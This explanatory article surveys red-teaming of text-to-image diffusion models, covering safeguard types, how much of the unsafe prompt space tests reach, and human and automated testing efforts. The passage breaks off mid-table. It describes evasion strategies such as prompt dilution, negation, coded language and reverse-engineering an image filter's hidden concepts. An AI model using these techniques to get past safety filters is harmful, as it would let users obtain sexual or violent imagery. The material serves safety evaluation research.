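# How much of the prompt space red-teaming and adversarial prompts reach in text-to-image diffusion models

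## How do text-to-image models work, and how are they kept from making unsafe images?

A text-to-image model is a computer program that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Well-known examples include Stable Diffusion, whose weights anyone can download, and commercial services such as Midjourney and the image generator in ChatGPT. People make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools alone, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

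Text-to-image models learn from captioned pictures, many of them from the web, and web collections include pornography and violence. Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION-5B, a collection of more than 5 billion image-text pairs, and *DREAM* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces the ability to make harmful images to data of that sort. Developers add safeguards, which they and outside researchers test with difficult prompts. People write some of these prompts, and programs produce others by altering or generating text until an unsafe image appears. The tests find some of the prompts that get past the safeguards, but it is much harder to say what share they find of all such prompts a user could type. That share depends on how the system turns a prompt into an image.

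### From prompt to picture

Given a harmless prompt such as "a kite over a beach", Stable Diffusion first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A text encoder, a neural network for language, adds start and end markers, pads the sequence to a fixed length and turns it into a table of numbers called the embedding. In *SafeGuider*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that the encoder's numbers for the end marker represent the meaning of the whole prompt.

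To save computation, the model works on a latent, a compressed version of the image, which starts as random noise. A second network takes the noisy latent and the prompt's embedding and estimates which part of the latent is noise. The program removes some of that noise and repeats the process until the latent is clean, and then a decoder expands it into pixels. The text influences every step through cross-attention, a mechanism that links regions of the image to particular tokens.

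To make the text count for more, the network produces two estimates at each step, one with the prompt and one without, and the program exaggerates the difference between them:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(z_t) + \eta\,[\epsilon(z_t, c) - \epsilon(z_t)]$$

Here $z_t$ is the latent at step $t$, $c$ is the prompt embedding, $\epsilon$ is the network's noise estimate, and $\eta$ is the guidance strength, typically 7.5 in Stable Diffusion. This formula is called classifier-free guidance, and two of the safeguards below modify it.

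Recent open models such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 use a variant called flow matching. The network in these models estimates a velocity, the direction in which to move the latent along a path from noise to image (Ziv and Sharif, 2026, *Haste Makes Waste?*). Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large takes 28 steps by default, and FLUX Dev takes 50. Developers also train faster versions that imitate the slower ones and need one to four steps.

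Because the process begins with noise, one prompt can give many different pictures. A number called the random seed fixes the initial noise, so using the same prompt, seed, model and settings normally reproduces the same picture, while changing the seed gives a new one. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) names the prompt and the seed as the main sources of variation in a model's output. According to *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), the initial noise affects colours, poses and layout whatever the prompt is about. It can also determine whether the picture matches the prompt. In an experiment from *All Seeds Are Not Equal* (2024), Stable Diffusion 2.1 was prompted to draw four objects of one kind against various backgrounds, and one seed gave 14 correct pictures out of 16 while another gave 3.

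Whether a prompt gives an unsafe image also depends on the seed. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) ran 256 prompts with 16 seeds each. About 57% of the prompts never gave an unsafe image, 2% gave one every time, and the remaining 40% did so with only some seeds. So calling a prompt unsafe often means that it has some chance of giving an unsafe image. If a prompt fails with one seed in sixteen, a tester who draws a single image will miss the failure about 94% of the time, and a tester who draws five will still miss it about 72% of the time. For one of their measures, Ziv and Sharif draw five images and count the prompt as unsafe if any of them is unsafe.

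### Five kinds of safeguard

Testers rarely work with an image model alone. The provider may add filters, and perhaps a language model that edits prompts. The target system is the image model together with any such additions. Suppose a provider forbids pictures of cats, as a harmless stand-in for pornography or gore. A request can then go through up to five kinds of safeguard before it becomes an image.

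A prompt filter checks the text before the model generates an image. Simple filters look for keywords or run a text classifier. Others, such as GuardT2I, translate the prompt's embedding back into ordinary language and check that. If cats were forbidden, either kind should stop "a cat on a sofa". But "a saucer of milk on a farmhouse doorstep" mentions no cat, and a model that has learned from many such photographs may well add one. A prompt that reads as harmless but yields a forbidden image is called implicitly adversarial. Synonyms also get past text filters, as Li and colleagues note, and *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (2026) examines prompts that combine ideas which are acceptable separately but harmful together. Some prompts produce a forbidden image only with certain random seeds, but a text filter treats a prompt the same way whatever the seed. If a prompt fails only occasionally,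 the filter must either refuse a request that would usually have been fine or let the occasional failure through.

The system can also rewrite the prompt, which *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* (2026) lists among the input-side defences, next to detection and rejection. A language model might change "a cat on a sofa" to "a cushion on a sofa", and the image model would never receive the original wording. SafeGuider, built by Qi and colleagues, does something similar one stage later. When its classifier flags an embedding, a search alters the input tokens until the embedding scores as safe while staying close to the harmless part of the request. In ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI added a thinking mode that reasons over a basic prompt before drawing, which is close to rewriting. Like a prompt filter, a rewriter handles text and cannot check what the image model will produce from it. Rewriting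 also complicates testing, because the text encoder no longer receives the tester's exact words, and an odd string of tokens that is useful only for its effect on the encoder may be changed or removed.

Safety guidance acts later, during denoising. The best-known method, Safe Latent Diffusion, adds a term to the guidance formula that pushes each noise estimate away from a list of unwanted concepts. Because it works on the partly formed image, it may remove a cat that the prompt never mentioned. However, it relies entirely on the model's own associations, so a concept that is neither on the list nor close to anything on it gets little or no push. It also can't act on the finished image. Safety guidance is part of the software around the weights, and Friedrich and colleagues point out that people who download an open model can remove any defence that operates only while the model is running.

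Concept erasure changes the weights themselves, so that the model no longer draws the concept. The influential method here is Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD. It keeps a frozen copy of the original network, $\epsilon^*$, and trains a second copy so that, given the word for the unwanted concept, $c$, its estimate matches

$$\epsilon^*(z_t) - \eta\,[\epsilon^*(z_t, c) - \epsilon^*(z_t)].$$

This is the guidance formula with the sign reversed, so the word "cat" now steers the image away from cats instead of towards them. Other methods train the model to treat the forbidden concept as a safe, related one ("cat" as "animal"), or calculate a direct edit to the layers that carry text into the image network.

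Erasure depends entirely on the words and images the developer chose during training, because it doesn't check requests as they arrive. Li and colleagues report that models that resist explicit words may still fail on metaphors and veiled references. Erasure also transfers poorly between architectures. Researchers designed most erasure methods for the first generation of Stable Diffusion, and Ziv and Sharif found that these methods were markedly weaker on fast models. On FLUX Schnell, which generates an image in four steps or fewer, the existing methods in their tests left an unsafe rate of at least 16.1%. Their own method, adapted to how such models are trained, reduced the rate to 4.6%.

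Filtering unsafe images out of the training data does not reliably stop a model from producing them. Friedrich and colleagues trained a model on about 8 million images after removing every one that a safety classifier flagged, then tested it on 10,000 prompts, nine in ten of them adversarial. It produced unsafe images 16.6% of the time. A stricter filter, which kept a training image only if four classifiers all passed it, lowered the figure to 13.6%. They attribute these results to the model's ability to assemble unsafe scenes from parts that are individually safe. Their evidence is indirect, since they reached this explanation by ruling out other causes. If they are right, neither a clean training set nor the erasure of a few named concepts can guarantee that the rest of the prompt space is harmless.

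The last safeguard is the image filter, which checks the finished picture and can therefore catch unsafe content whatever prompt produced it. Earlier releases of Stable Diffusion came with one called the Safety Checker. It uses CLIP, a model that represents images and texts in a common space, to measure how close the picture is to preset sensitive concepts. There are 17 of these concepts, according to *From Seed to Harvest* (2025). If the picture is too close to any of them, the user gets a black image. The filter misses harms outside the 17, and changes of style or composition can move a picture away from a concept that a person would still recognise in it. A filter that checks only the image also can't take the prompt into account, which sometimes determines whether a picture is abusive. Newer moderation models can check the prompt and the image together.

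Developers cannot set every safeguard to its maximum strength without affecting harmless use. Qi and colleagues show that changing the model's weights can degrade images for ordinary prompts, such as one for a woman walking along a pavement, while filters give well-meaning but careless users a refusal or a black square.

### Red-teaming, jailbreaking and access

Red-teaming is a broad search for failures. For image models, testers act as users might and try to find as many different prompts as possible that lead to unsafe output. Jailbreaking is narrower, because the attacker already has a request that the system refuses and wants to get it through. In the stand-in case, a jailbreaker starts from "a cat on a sofa" and looks for a wording that works. A red team would also want to find the saucer of milk, which rewording the sofa prompt is unlikely to reveal.

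The literature does not keep red-teaming and adversarial prompting separate. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) describes Prompting4Debugging, an automated attack on Stable Diffusion, as a tool for finding jailbreak prompts, and a related attack, Ring-A-Bell, as a red-teaming tool. Li and colleagues, who do draw the distinction, class both methods as red-teaming but note that such methods borrow jailbreaking techniques. Qi and colleagues class both as adversarial attacks. A method's label is therefore a poor guide to how widely it searches. Where the search begins and how far it can move from that point are more useful guides.

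The search also depends on what information it can use. In white-box testing, the tester has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output. An attack can use them to calculate which token to replace instead of guessing. In black-box testing, the tester sends prompts and works only from the replies. The term describes the access a test uses, regardless of who owns the model. *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* treats open models as black boxes, using only their normal interfaces even though the weights were available.

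Black-box systems vary in how much their replies reveal. An all-black picture shows only that some filter blocked the request. *API Issue*, a developer's post on OpenAI's forum, quotes a more informative refusal, which named the stage that blocked the request (output) and the category (sexual). An attacker could learn from this that the prompt had passed the earlier checks.

Outside researchers can do white-box work only where the weights are public, which is one reason so many attacks began on Stable Diffusion. *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026) describes the commercial generators DALL·E 3, Google's Nano Banana 2 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 as layered systems, each with a prompt classifier, a model trained to avoid prohibited content, and output moderation. It calls this a substantially harder setting than the open diffusion models used in most earlier research. Not every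 commercial generator is a diffusion model of the kind described above. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) contrasts the company's DALL·E 3 series with a newer generator built into GPT-4o, a general model for text, images and sound.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) gives a rare breakdown of how a layered safety system handles adversarial prompts. A language model checks each request against policy before it reaches the image generator. A second model then examines all input text and images, and finally the output picture. OpenAI ran a fixed set of adversarial prompts through the whole system. The Sunburst version of the model returned a safe picture for 77.0% of them, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% ended in an unsafe image that a user would have seen. The results differed greatly by subject, so a black-box tester would see mostly refusals for sexual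 content (89.1% blocked, 10.4% safe pictures) and mostly safe pictures for hate (11.9% blocked, 87.7% safe pictures).

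## What would it mean to cover the prompt space?

OpenAI's figure of 1.09% is a share of the adversarial prompts that the company chose to run. Coverage is a share of all the prompts that would make the system return an unsafe image, which is a much larger set. To work with coverage, testers need a definition of that set, and Li and colleagues give one in *DREAM*.

### The unsafe set

Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the vocabulary of tokens and $T$ the maximum length of a prompt. The prompt space $\mathcal{X}$ contains every sequence of up to $T$ tokens, which Li and colleagues write as $\mathcal{V}^T$. The target system $G$ turns a prompt $x$ into an image $G(x)$. An ideal judge $\mathcal{O}$ returns 1 if that image is unsafe, and 0 if it is safe or a filter blocked the request. The unsafe set is then

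$$\mathcal{A} = \{x \in \mathcal{X} : \mathcal{O}(G(x)) = 1\}.$$

Because $G$ includes the filters, a provider can change the unsafe set without modifying the image model. For example, 91% of the sexual prompts from MMA-Diffusion, an automated attack whose prompts are often unreadable, succeeded on an unfiltered Stable Diffusion 1.5. None succeeded after Li and colleagues added a filter that rejects text unlikely to be a real sentence.

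No ideal judge exists, since people disagree about what is unsafe and the answer can depend on culture and context. Testers use a score $S$ instead, such as the confidence of an image classifier, and count an image as unsafe if the score reaches a threshold $\tau$:

$$\mathcal{A}_\tau = \{x \in \mathcal{X} : S(G(x)) \geq \tau\}.$$

This set overlaps with $\mathcal{A}$ but is not identical to it. Li and colleagues showed part of the difference by using their own judge, a classifier, as the target system's image filter. Three of the paper's authors then judged the images it passed. When the filter was set to block 5% of harmless images, they still found at least one of three images unsafe for 16.7% of the attack's prompts. The figure rose to 43.3% with a laxer setting that blocked 1% of harmless images.

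The definition also gives each prompt a single image, although the random seed can change the result. *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025) criticises earlier datasets on this point, because they label prompts from the text alone. A better definition can borrow from research on language models. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give each query an elicitation probability, the chance that a fresh output shows the unwanted behaviour. For an image model with random seed $s$, this would be

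$$p(x) = \Pr_s[\mathcal{O}(G(x, s)) = 1].$$

A prompt then belongs to the unsafe set if $p(x)$ is above some cut-off. The choice of cut-off matters a great deal because many of the prompts that Friedrich and colleagues tested produced unsafe images with only some seeds. Li and colleagues generate three images per prompt and count the prompt as a success if any image is unsafe.

### Counting the prompts

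For an arbitrary target system, the only general method sure to find the whole unsafe set is to try every prompt. Early versions of Stable Diffusion read prompts through the text encoder of CLIP, and its configuration file on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, lists 49,408 tokens and 77 positions. The start and end markers take up two positions, which leaves 75 for the user's text. The number of full-length prompts is therefore

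$$49{,}408^{75} \approx 10^{352}.$$

Shorter prompts add only about 0.002% to this total.

Prompting4Debugging, the attack on Stable Diffusion mentioned earlier, needs roughly 3,000 rounds of running and adjusting to produce one prompt. According to Li and colleagues, that takes about 30 minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. One A100 running all year would produce 17,520 prompts, or about one in $10^{348}$ of the total. The prompt generator in *DREAM* is much faster. After 12 hours of training, it produced more than 1,000 working prompts in about five minutes. At that rate, it would produce about 100 million in a year, which is still only one in $10^{344}$ of the total.

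Even short prompts are too numerous to enumerate. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) gives average lengths of 8 to 20 tokens for several sets of unsafe prompts. There are more than $10^{37}$ possible sequences of eight tokens and about $10^{94}$ of twenty.

However, these tiny fractions are a poor measure of how good a test is. Nearly all of the $10^{352}$ sequences are gibberish that no ordinary user would type, although a deliberate attacker might. A vast number of the readable ones describe much the same picture. Suppose a provider forbids cats and "a cat on a sofa" gets through. Varying the breed, sofa colour, room and time of day, with twenty options for each, gives 160,000 versions of that prompt. A tester who tries a handful will probably learn most of what the full set would reveal, and a developer who fixes the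 underlying weakness may fix them all at once. But someone could collect all 160,000 and still miss a different kind of prompt, such as the one about the saucer of milk on the farmhouse doorstep.

### Five senses of coverage

How much of the prompt space a test covers depends on what one counts. Suppose a provider forbids cats, dogs and horses, and a tester finds 1,000 prompts that get past the safeguards, all misspelt requests for a cat on a sofa. The tester has found many prompts but covered only one of the three forbidden animals.

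| What one counts | What the 1,000 prompts reach | Does anyone know the total? |
|---|---|---|
| Strings | 1,000 strings | For the prompt space, yes; for the unsafe set, no |
| Meanings | One, a cat on a sofa | No |
| Attack strategies | One, misspelling | No, since people keep inventing new ones |
| Harm categories | One of three | Yes, the provider's policy lists them |
| Real users' requests | However many users misspell such requests | The provider can estimate it from its logs |

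To count meanings, a tester needs a rule for when two prompts mean the same thing. Researchers usually compare embeddings, so the count depends on how well the similarity score captures meaning. They also have to decide which meanings are in scope. Ma, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models*, look only for implicitly adversarial prompts, so "a cat on a sofa" doesn't count, even if the image shows a cat. A test could cover this narrower set well and still miss blunt requests that the filters let through.

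An experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that attack strategies need to be counted separately. They fine-tuned copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5, each to resist the prompts found by one attack method, then tested each copy against the other methods' prompts. Copies tuned on the older methods' prompts generally defended poorly against prompts from other methods. Testing a system with a thousand prompts from one method may therefore reveal little about how well it would resist another.

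Harm categories are the easiest to cover because the list is finite. OpenAI reports results for ChatGPT Images 2.5 in nine policy areas, including an "other" area for religious figures, fabricated depictions of real people and jailbreak attempts. A test could cover all nine with one prompt per area and still leave almost everything within each area untried.

Counting real users' requests means weighting each prompt by how often people send it, so failures that many users meet count for more than those nobody triggers. Outside researchers seldom see a provider's traffic, and the public data they use instead varies greatly by source. *DiffusionDB* (2022) collects prompts from the official Stable Diffusion server on the chat platform Discord. The server had strict rules against sexual, violent and hateful images. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) found that on CivitAI, a site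 where people share image models and pictures, the proportion of images rated not safe for work rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% by the end of December 2024. A test matched to the Discord server would therefore be a poor guide to CivitAI.

### How much a clean result proves

If a tester can sample real requests at random, there is a simple guarantee. Say the tester draws $n$ requests, runs each once with a fresh random seed, and sees no unsafe image. If the true failure rate is $p$ per request, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. At 95% confidence, the tester can rule out any $p$ that makes this chance smaller than 5%. The upper limit is therefore the solution of

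$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{or}\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, and so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is a standard tool in medicine, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes using it to put an upper bound on the risk of a side effect that no patient had during a drug's trials.

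If 10,000 random prompts produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 300 per million requests. People make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, so a rate that high would mean 1.2 million unsafe images a week. The true rate could be far lower, or zero, but a test of this size cannot show that. Lowering the limit to one failure per million would take about 3 million random requests with no failures.

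Small tests allow for a much higher true failure rate. In the system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI reports that 0.00% of its adversarial prompts about extremism led to an unsafe image that a user would have seen. OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts, but every percentage for that subject fits a set of 39, or a multiple of 39. If there were 39, and they were a random sample of such prompts, the upper limit on the true failure rate would be about 7.4%. The previous model's score of 2.56% would then mean that it failed on one more prompt than the new model.

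The bound loosens further if the judge misses unsafe images. If it recognises only half of them, the bound after 10,000 clean prompts doubles to 600 per million.

Near-duplicates have a similar effect. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, which concerns language models, applies a standard correction for prompts that come in families of paraphrases. If the average family has $m$ prompts and results within a family have correlation $\rho$, the effective number of prompts is roughly

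$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

With families of 25 prompts and a correlation of 0.1 within each family, 10,000 prompts are equivalent to about 2,900 independent ones, and the limit rises to roughly 1,000 failures per million. Kaur is stricter about adaptive testing, where each new prompt depends on the last reply. If an expert sends a hundred prompts this way, Kaur counts them as one trial because the results are not independent. The expert would have to start from scratch to run a second trial.

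A larger problem for red-teaming is that testers pick prompts they expect to cause trouble, whereas the bound requires a random sample of the requests it describes. Kaur argues that a clean result on one distribution of prompts places no upper limit on failures under another, unless something links the two. Failures may occur on prompts that users often send but testers almost never try. For example, a prompt filter could block all 10,000 of a tester's prompts that name cats, while people who ask for farmhouse scenes keep getting cats.

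Kaur also measured how far apart such distributions can be. The prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used sets of harmful requests for language models, were a little over three times as similar to one another as to a sample of 9,089 real user queries. The sample represents ordinary use, and Kaur accepts that the two sets might be much closer to what real attackers send. Nobody has published a large enough collection of real attacks to check.

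Surviving adversarial prompts suggests that a system can cope with other prompts only if testers know what is hard for the system. The saucer of milk looks easy, but it is harder for a prompt filter than any sentence containing "cat". Failure rates on adversarial prompts also don't carry over to ordinary use. OpenAI warns that its results do not show how often such prompts arise in production, so its 1.09% failure rate does not imply about 11,000 unsafe images per million requests.

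Random sampling is a poor way to find rare failures, though. If one request in a million fails, a sample of 10,000 random requests has about a 1% chance of including a failure. A skilled tester may find one in an afternoon, but won't learn how common such failures are.

Jones and colleagues estimate the probability that each of a few hundred or a thousand queries elicits a harmful output, fit a trend to the ten highest probabilities, and extrapolate to a deployment many times larger. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, their forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. The method could in principle work for image models, but testers would have to generate many images per prompt to estimate each probability. It also assumes that test queries and deployed queries come from the same distribution, so it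 can compensate for a small red-team sample but not for prompts that are unrepresentative of deployment.

### Is a representative subset enough?

Li and colleagues accept that nobody can recover the whole unsafe set, but argue that developers don't need all of it to repair their systems. A good subset is enough if training a model to resist a moderate number of diverse, representative prompts also protects it against many similar ones.

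For this to work, a repair has to spread from the prompts in the subset to the rest of their kind. Li and colleagues have some evidence that it can. In their fine-tuning experiment, the copy trained on *DREAM*'s prompts had the lowest failure rate on every set of test prompts, including sets from methods not used in its training. But the repairs evidently did not spread far enough with ESD and UCE, two concept-erasure methods they cite in support of the reply. Their own attack got a sexual image from 72% of its prompts on a model treated with ESD and from 89% on one treated with UCE.

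The subset also has to include something from every important kind of failure, which is much harder to check. A developer would need a list of the kinds, and the search was supposed to produce that list. The fine-tuning experiment cannot show whether the subset includes them all, because people or programs had already found all its test prompts. A kind of failure that no existing method reaches would be missing from both the training and test prompts, and the repaired model would look safer than it was.

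## What do human-written prompts and the standard datasets cover?

A person with a few ordinary prompts can sometimes find a kind of failure that a developer overlooked. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) did so in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, which examined the Safety Checker, the image filter in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The filter's code was public, but its developers had released the 17 concepts it checks for only as CLIP embeddings, which don't show the original words, so people who built products on the model couldn't easily learn what the filter blocked.

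Rando and colleagues first typed requests for different kinds of disturbing pictures. The filter blocked many straightforward requests for nudity, but it let through violence and gore, including violence against children, and did not limit realistic pictures of public figures. To find out why, they used a dictionary attack, a technique from password cracking. They ran a long list of candidate words through CLIP's text encoder and compared the results with the filter's hidden embeddings. They identified 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and the other two almost exactly, and all 17 referred to sex or nudity. Three further embeddings represented children. When a picture is close to one of these, the filter becomes stricter about the 17 main concepts, but none of them covers violence, so violent pictures of children still passed.

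An automated attack aimed at nudity could have found thousands of prompts that got past this filter without revealing that it didn't check for violence. The researchers needed only a handful of prompts to find this, partly because almost any violent request would get through. Narrower weaknesses take more insight to find. The researchers found one such weakness to prompt dilution, which means adding harmless detail to a request. A filter meant to block cats, for example, might block a close-up of a cat but pass a crowded market scene with a cat among the stalls, because the embedding represents the whole picture and most of it has nothing to do with cats. One diluted prompt got sexual content past the real filter about half the time.

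OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports a similar problem with the generator's image filter, which performed poorly on pictures in which only a small area was offensive. OpenAI made new training examples by pasting sexual images over a fifth of the area of harmless ones. Training on these raised detection from 48.4% to 64.1% on a test set of 64 pictures, many with small offensive areas. Having the filter also check three separate crops of each picture raised detection to 78.1%, which still left 14 of the 64 undetected.

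### Expert testers and fixed test sets

Developers also invite outsiders to test their systems before release. According to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022), in February 2022 OpenAI asked 23 external researchers to look for flaws in DALL·E 2. The researchers recommended giving access only to trusted users at first, and OpenAI started with about 400 people.

OpenAI had staff and outside testers red-team DALL·E 3 at several points during development. The subjects included weapons, false information, sexual imagery (requested or not) and bias in how the model portrays people. Testing showed that early versions responded to visual synonyms, harmless words for things that look like forbidden ones. OpenAI describes the exercise as exploratory, not a comprehensive assessment of the risks. The testers used both ChatGPT and the API, which sometimes had different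 safeguards, so the results also depended on which one they used.

The company also let a small group of users try an early version and analysed more than 100,000 of their requests. About 3,500 of the resulting images contained public figures, and the system occasionally drew public figures whom the user had not named. Some images of medical scenes contained nudity. OpenAI had GPT-4 write extra test prompts for problems that rarely appear in this kind of data, such as unintended sexual content.

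To test the image generator in GPT-4o, OpenAI (2025) recruited people from its Red Teaming Network, a pool of vetted outside experts, and from the data company Scale AI. The testers explored a list of priority topics and could use any jailbreaks they liked. OpenAI then converted thousands of their conversations into an automated evaluation that measures both unsafe output and needless refusals. A company can easily rerun an evaluation like this on every new version, but the evaluation covers only the kinds of failure that testers had already thought of.

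OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports an automated test with 3,112 adversarial prompts. In the standard mode, 685 of them (22%) produced a picture that broke the company's policy. The prompt and image safeguards together caught 658 of those pictures, leaving 27 that would have reached a user. OpenAI also asked a bioweapons expert to examine images, such as infographics, that might help a novice make dangerous substances. The expert judged a few of them accurate enough to potentially help, and the company wrote a new safety rule for biological content in images. Few ordinary testers could have judged this, because they would need to know whether the instructions in a diagram were correct.

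The card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, from September 2026, describes only automated tests of harmful imagery and mentions no outside testers. OpenAI's percentages for extremism could have come from a set of 39 prompts. For other subjects, the smallest sets that fit its percentages include 467 prompts about violence and gore, 193 about sexual content and 118 about abuse. If those are the real sizes, OpenAI tested violence and gore with about twelve times as many prompts as extremism. A single overall failure rate would then depend heavily on how many prompts the developer wrote about each subject.

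### Opening the test to the public

A company's own testers may share the same blind spots, and outsiders rarely see their prompts. Adversarial Nibbler, a public competition, was meant to address both problems. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes its first round, which ran from July to October 2023. The organisers asked for implicitly adversarial prompts. OpenAI had acknowledged that its early tests of DALL·E 2 poorly covered the failures such prompts cause.

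Participants typed a prompt and saw up to 12 images from DALL·E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion, in random order and without the models' names. They could change the prompt and try again as often as they liked, and the website saved every attempt. When they found a harmful image, they submitted it with the strategy they had used, a version of the prompt that described the harm openly, the type of harm, and any social group the image targeted.

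Five professional raters then judged each submission. A participant earned 0.2 points for every rater who considered the prompt safe and the image unsafe. To discourage people from repeating the same trick, the organisers multiplied the total by a creativity score, which measured how much a participant's prompts varied in meaning and type of failure. The rewards were a place on a public leaderboard and a chance to publish at a workshop, so the competition appealed mainly to academics.

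In all, 214 people tried about 12,000 different prompts, and 88 of them submitted a total of 1,518 pairs of prompt and image. One participant tried about 7,161 prompts, more than half of all attempts, and supplied over a third of the submissions. Quaye and colleagues analysed only a random sample of this person's work so that it would not dominate the results. The typical participant tried seven prompts. Website statistics suggest that over 70% of participants came from North America and Europe, and almost none from Africa. The organisers later campaigned to recruit people in sub-Saharan Africa.

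#### Strategies and harms

In half of the submissions, participants reported no deliberate strategy and could not tell why the model had failed. Other submissions used sensitive terms such as the names of social groups (24%), things that look like something forbidden (14%), combinations of safe ideas that become unsafe together (11%) and coded language (10%). Some submissions fit more than one category.

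The researchers identified further strategies, not on the original form, from the participants' own descriptions. One was negation, which works because image models often ignore words like "no". If cats were forbidden, a request for "a sofa with no cat on it" might well produce a cat. Other participants used vague phrases that leave the model to fill in a stereotype, or expressions with a second meaning familiar only in a particular culture. Some asked for scenes that break a religious rule, which a tester who doesn't know the rule wouldn't think to try. Strategies like these are a strong argument for a public competition, because the organisers had not thought to list them in advance.

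The raters often disagreed with participants about what had gone wrong. The difference was greatest for stereotypes:

| Type of harm | Submissions labelled by the participant | Submissions where at least three of five raters agreed on the label |
|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 821 | 769 |
| Stereotypes and bias | 407 | 3 |
| Violent or graphic | 322 | 214 |
| Hate symbols, hate groups and harassment | 36 | 4 |
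| Other | 94 | 38 |

Quaye and colleagues suggest that people's backgrounds and experiences affect what they regard as a stereotype, and concede that their 14 raters were probably less diverse than the participants. If a participant recognised an insult that the raters did not know, a majority vote would discard a real discovery. Some participants may also have seen stereotypes where few others would. The counts are consistent with both explanations, so the first round could have covered stereotypes fairly well or hardly at all.

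About half of the prompts got at least three "safe" votes from the raters. Based on the published figures, only about 470 of the roughly 1,500 first-round submissions were clear examples of implicitly adversarial prompts, where most raters considered the prompt safe but most did not consider the image safe.

After four rounds, the dataset had grown to 6,105 prompts, according to *From Seed to Harvest*, a 2025 paper by some of the same researchers. Removing duplicates left 3,748. Participants could submit the same prompt several times with different images, so the duplicates don't show that they were running out of ideas. The collection was still uneven, with eight times as many sexual prompts as hateful ones.

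This imbalance may have arisen because sexual images are easier to trigger or recognise, because participants preferred to look for them, or both. The points system did not require anyone to cover every type of harm, so the prompts show only what participants chose to try. Because of the imbalance, a model's average failure rate on the full set would mostly reflect how it handles sexual content.

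### What testers are told to look for

Testers' instructions also affect what they find. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, and identified 13 ways in which the instructions varied. Some testers received a single broad request to make the system misbehave, while others received detailed lists of defined harms. Time limits ranged from half an hour to two weeks.

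To measure the effect, the researchers took five sets of instructions written for human testers, including ones from Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute. A language model adapted each set to three areas of harm (autonomy, physical and psychological) and three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. The same model then followed each version to write attacks on five language models. A separate judge model scored just over 20,800 of the replies.

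When the instructions included examples of attacks, 21.7% of attempts succeeded, compared with 14.4% without examples. The success rate was lower when the instructions defined harm (15.1%) than when they didn't (18.7%). Both comparisons use only five original sets of instructions, so other differences between the sets may explain part of the effect. The evidence on the area of harm is stronger because the researchers varied it deliberately. Changing the area typically changed the odds of a successful attack by a factor of 1.24, nearly as much as changing the target model (1.31).

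More detailed instructions to testers did not reliably make attacks more successful. For physical harm, attacks succeeded 14.6% of the time when the instructions named only the broad area and 12.5% when they named a specific harm. For psychological harm, the most specific instructions had the highest success rate, at 22.7%. Very specific instructions can focus testers' effort, but they can also direct testers to the subjects with the strongest safeguards.

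All the attackers in this experiment were AI systems, and all the targets produced text, so the percentages may not apply to people testing image models. But the study also concludes that finding no examples of a harm is weak evidence of safety if the instructions didn't mention that harm, and this holds for any exercise. Adversarial Nibbler, for instance, gave participants four main types of harm and a page of examples. Only 6% of submissions used its "other" option, perhaps because other harms are rare, or because the form drew people's attention to the four it named.

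### Expanding human prompts with language models

*From Seed to Harvest* tries to make up for the small size and imbalance of Adversarial Nibbler. Its method, Seed2Harvest, has language models write variations on human-written prompts. The researchers chose 250 prompts from each of four categories (bias, hate, sexual content and violence), using prompts from as many participants as possible. They also condensed the participants' descriptions into seven strategies: coded language, double meanings, visual similarity, negation, vagueness, changes of place and changes of demographic group.

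For each starting prompt and strategy, four language models each wrote five variations. An algorithm sorted the 20 results into four clusters by meaning and picked one from each. Seven strategies with four variations each would have turned 1,000 prompts into 28,000, but the language models refused some of the more sensitive requests, leaving 27,650. The expansion took about 12 hours of computing, compared with months to run the competition. Five image models then generated an image for each prompt, producing more than 138,000 images.

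The researchers compared the expanded set with the 1,000 human prompts and with two simpler methods. One method gave the language models a human prompt without a strategy, and the other gave them a strategy without a human prompt. The researchers used three automated classifiers to label images as safe or unsafe. These were NudeNet, which detects nudity, Q16, which detects inappropriate content more generally, and the Stable Diffusion filter that Rando and colleagues had examined.

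| Prompts | Unsafe according to NudeNet | Unsafe according to the Stable Diffusion filter | Unsafe according to Q16 | Different place names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human prompts | 41.1% | 15.4% | 18.4% | 58 |
| Written from a human prompt only | 40.0% | 3.0% | 16.7% | 186 |
| Written from a strategy only | 51.4% | 1.5% | 12.5% | 130 |
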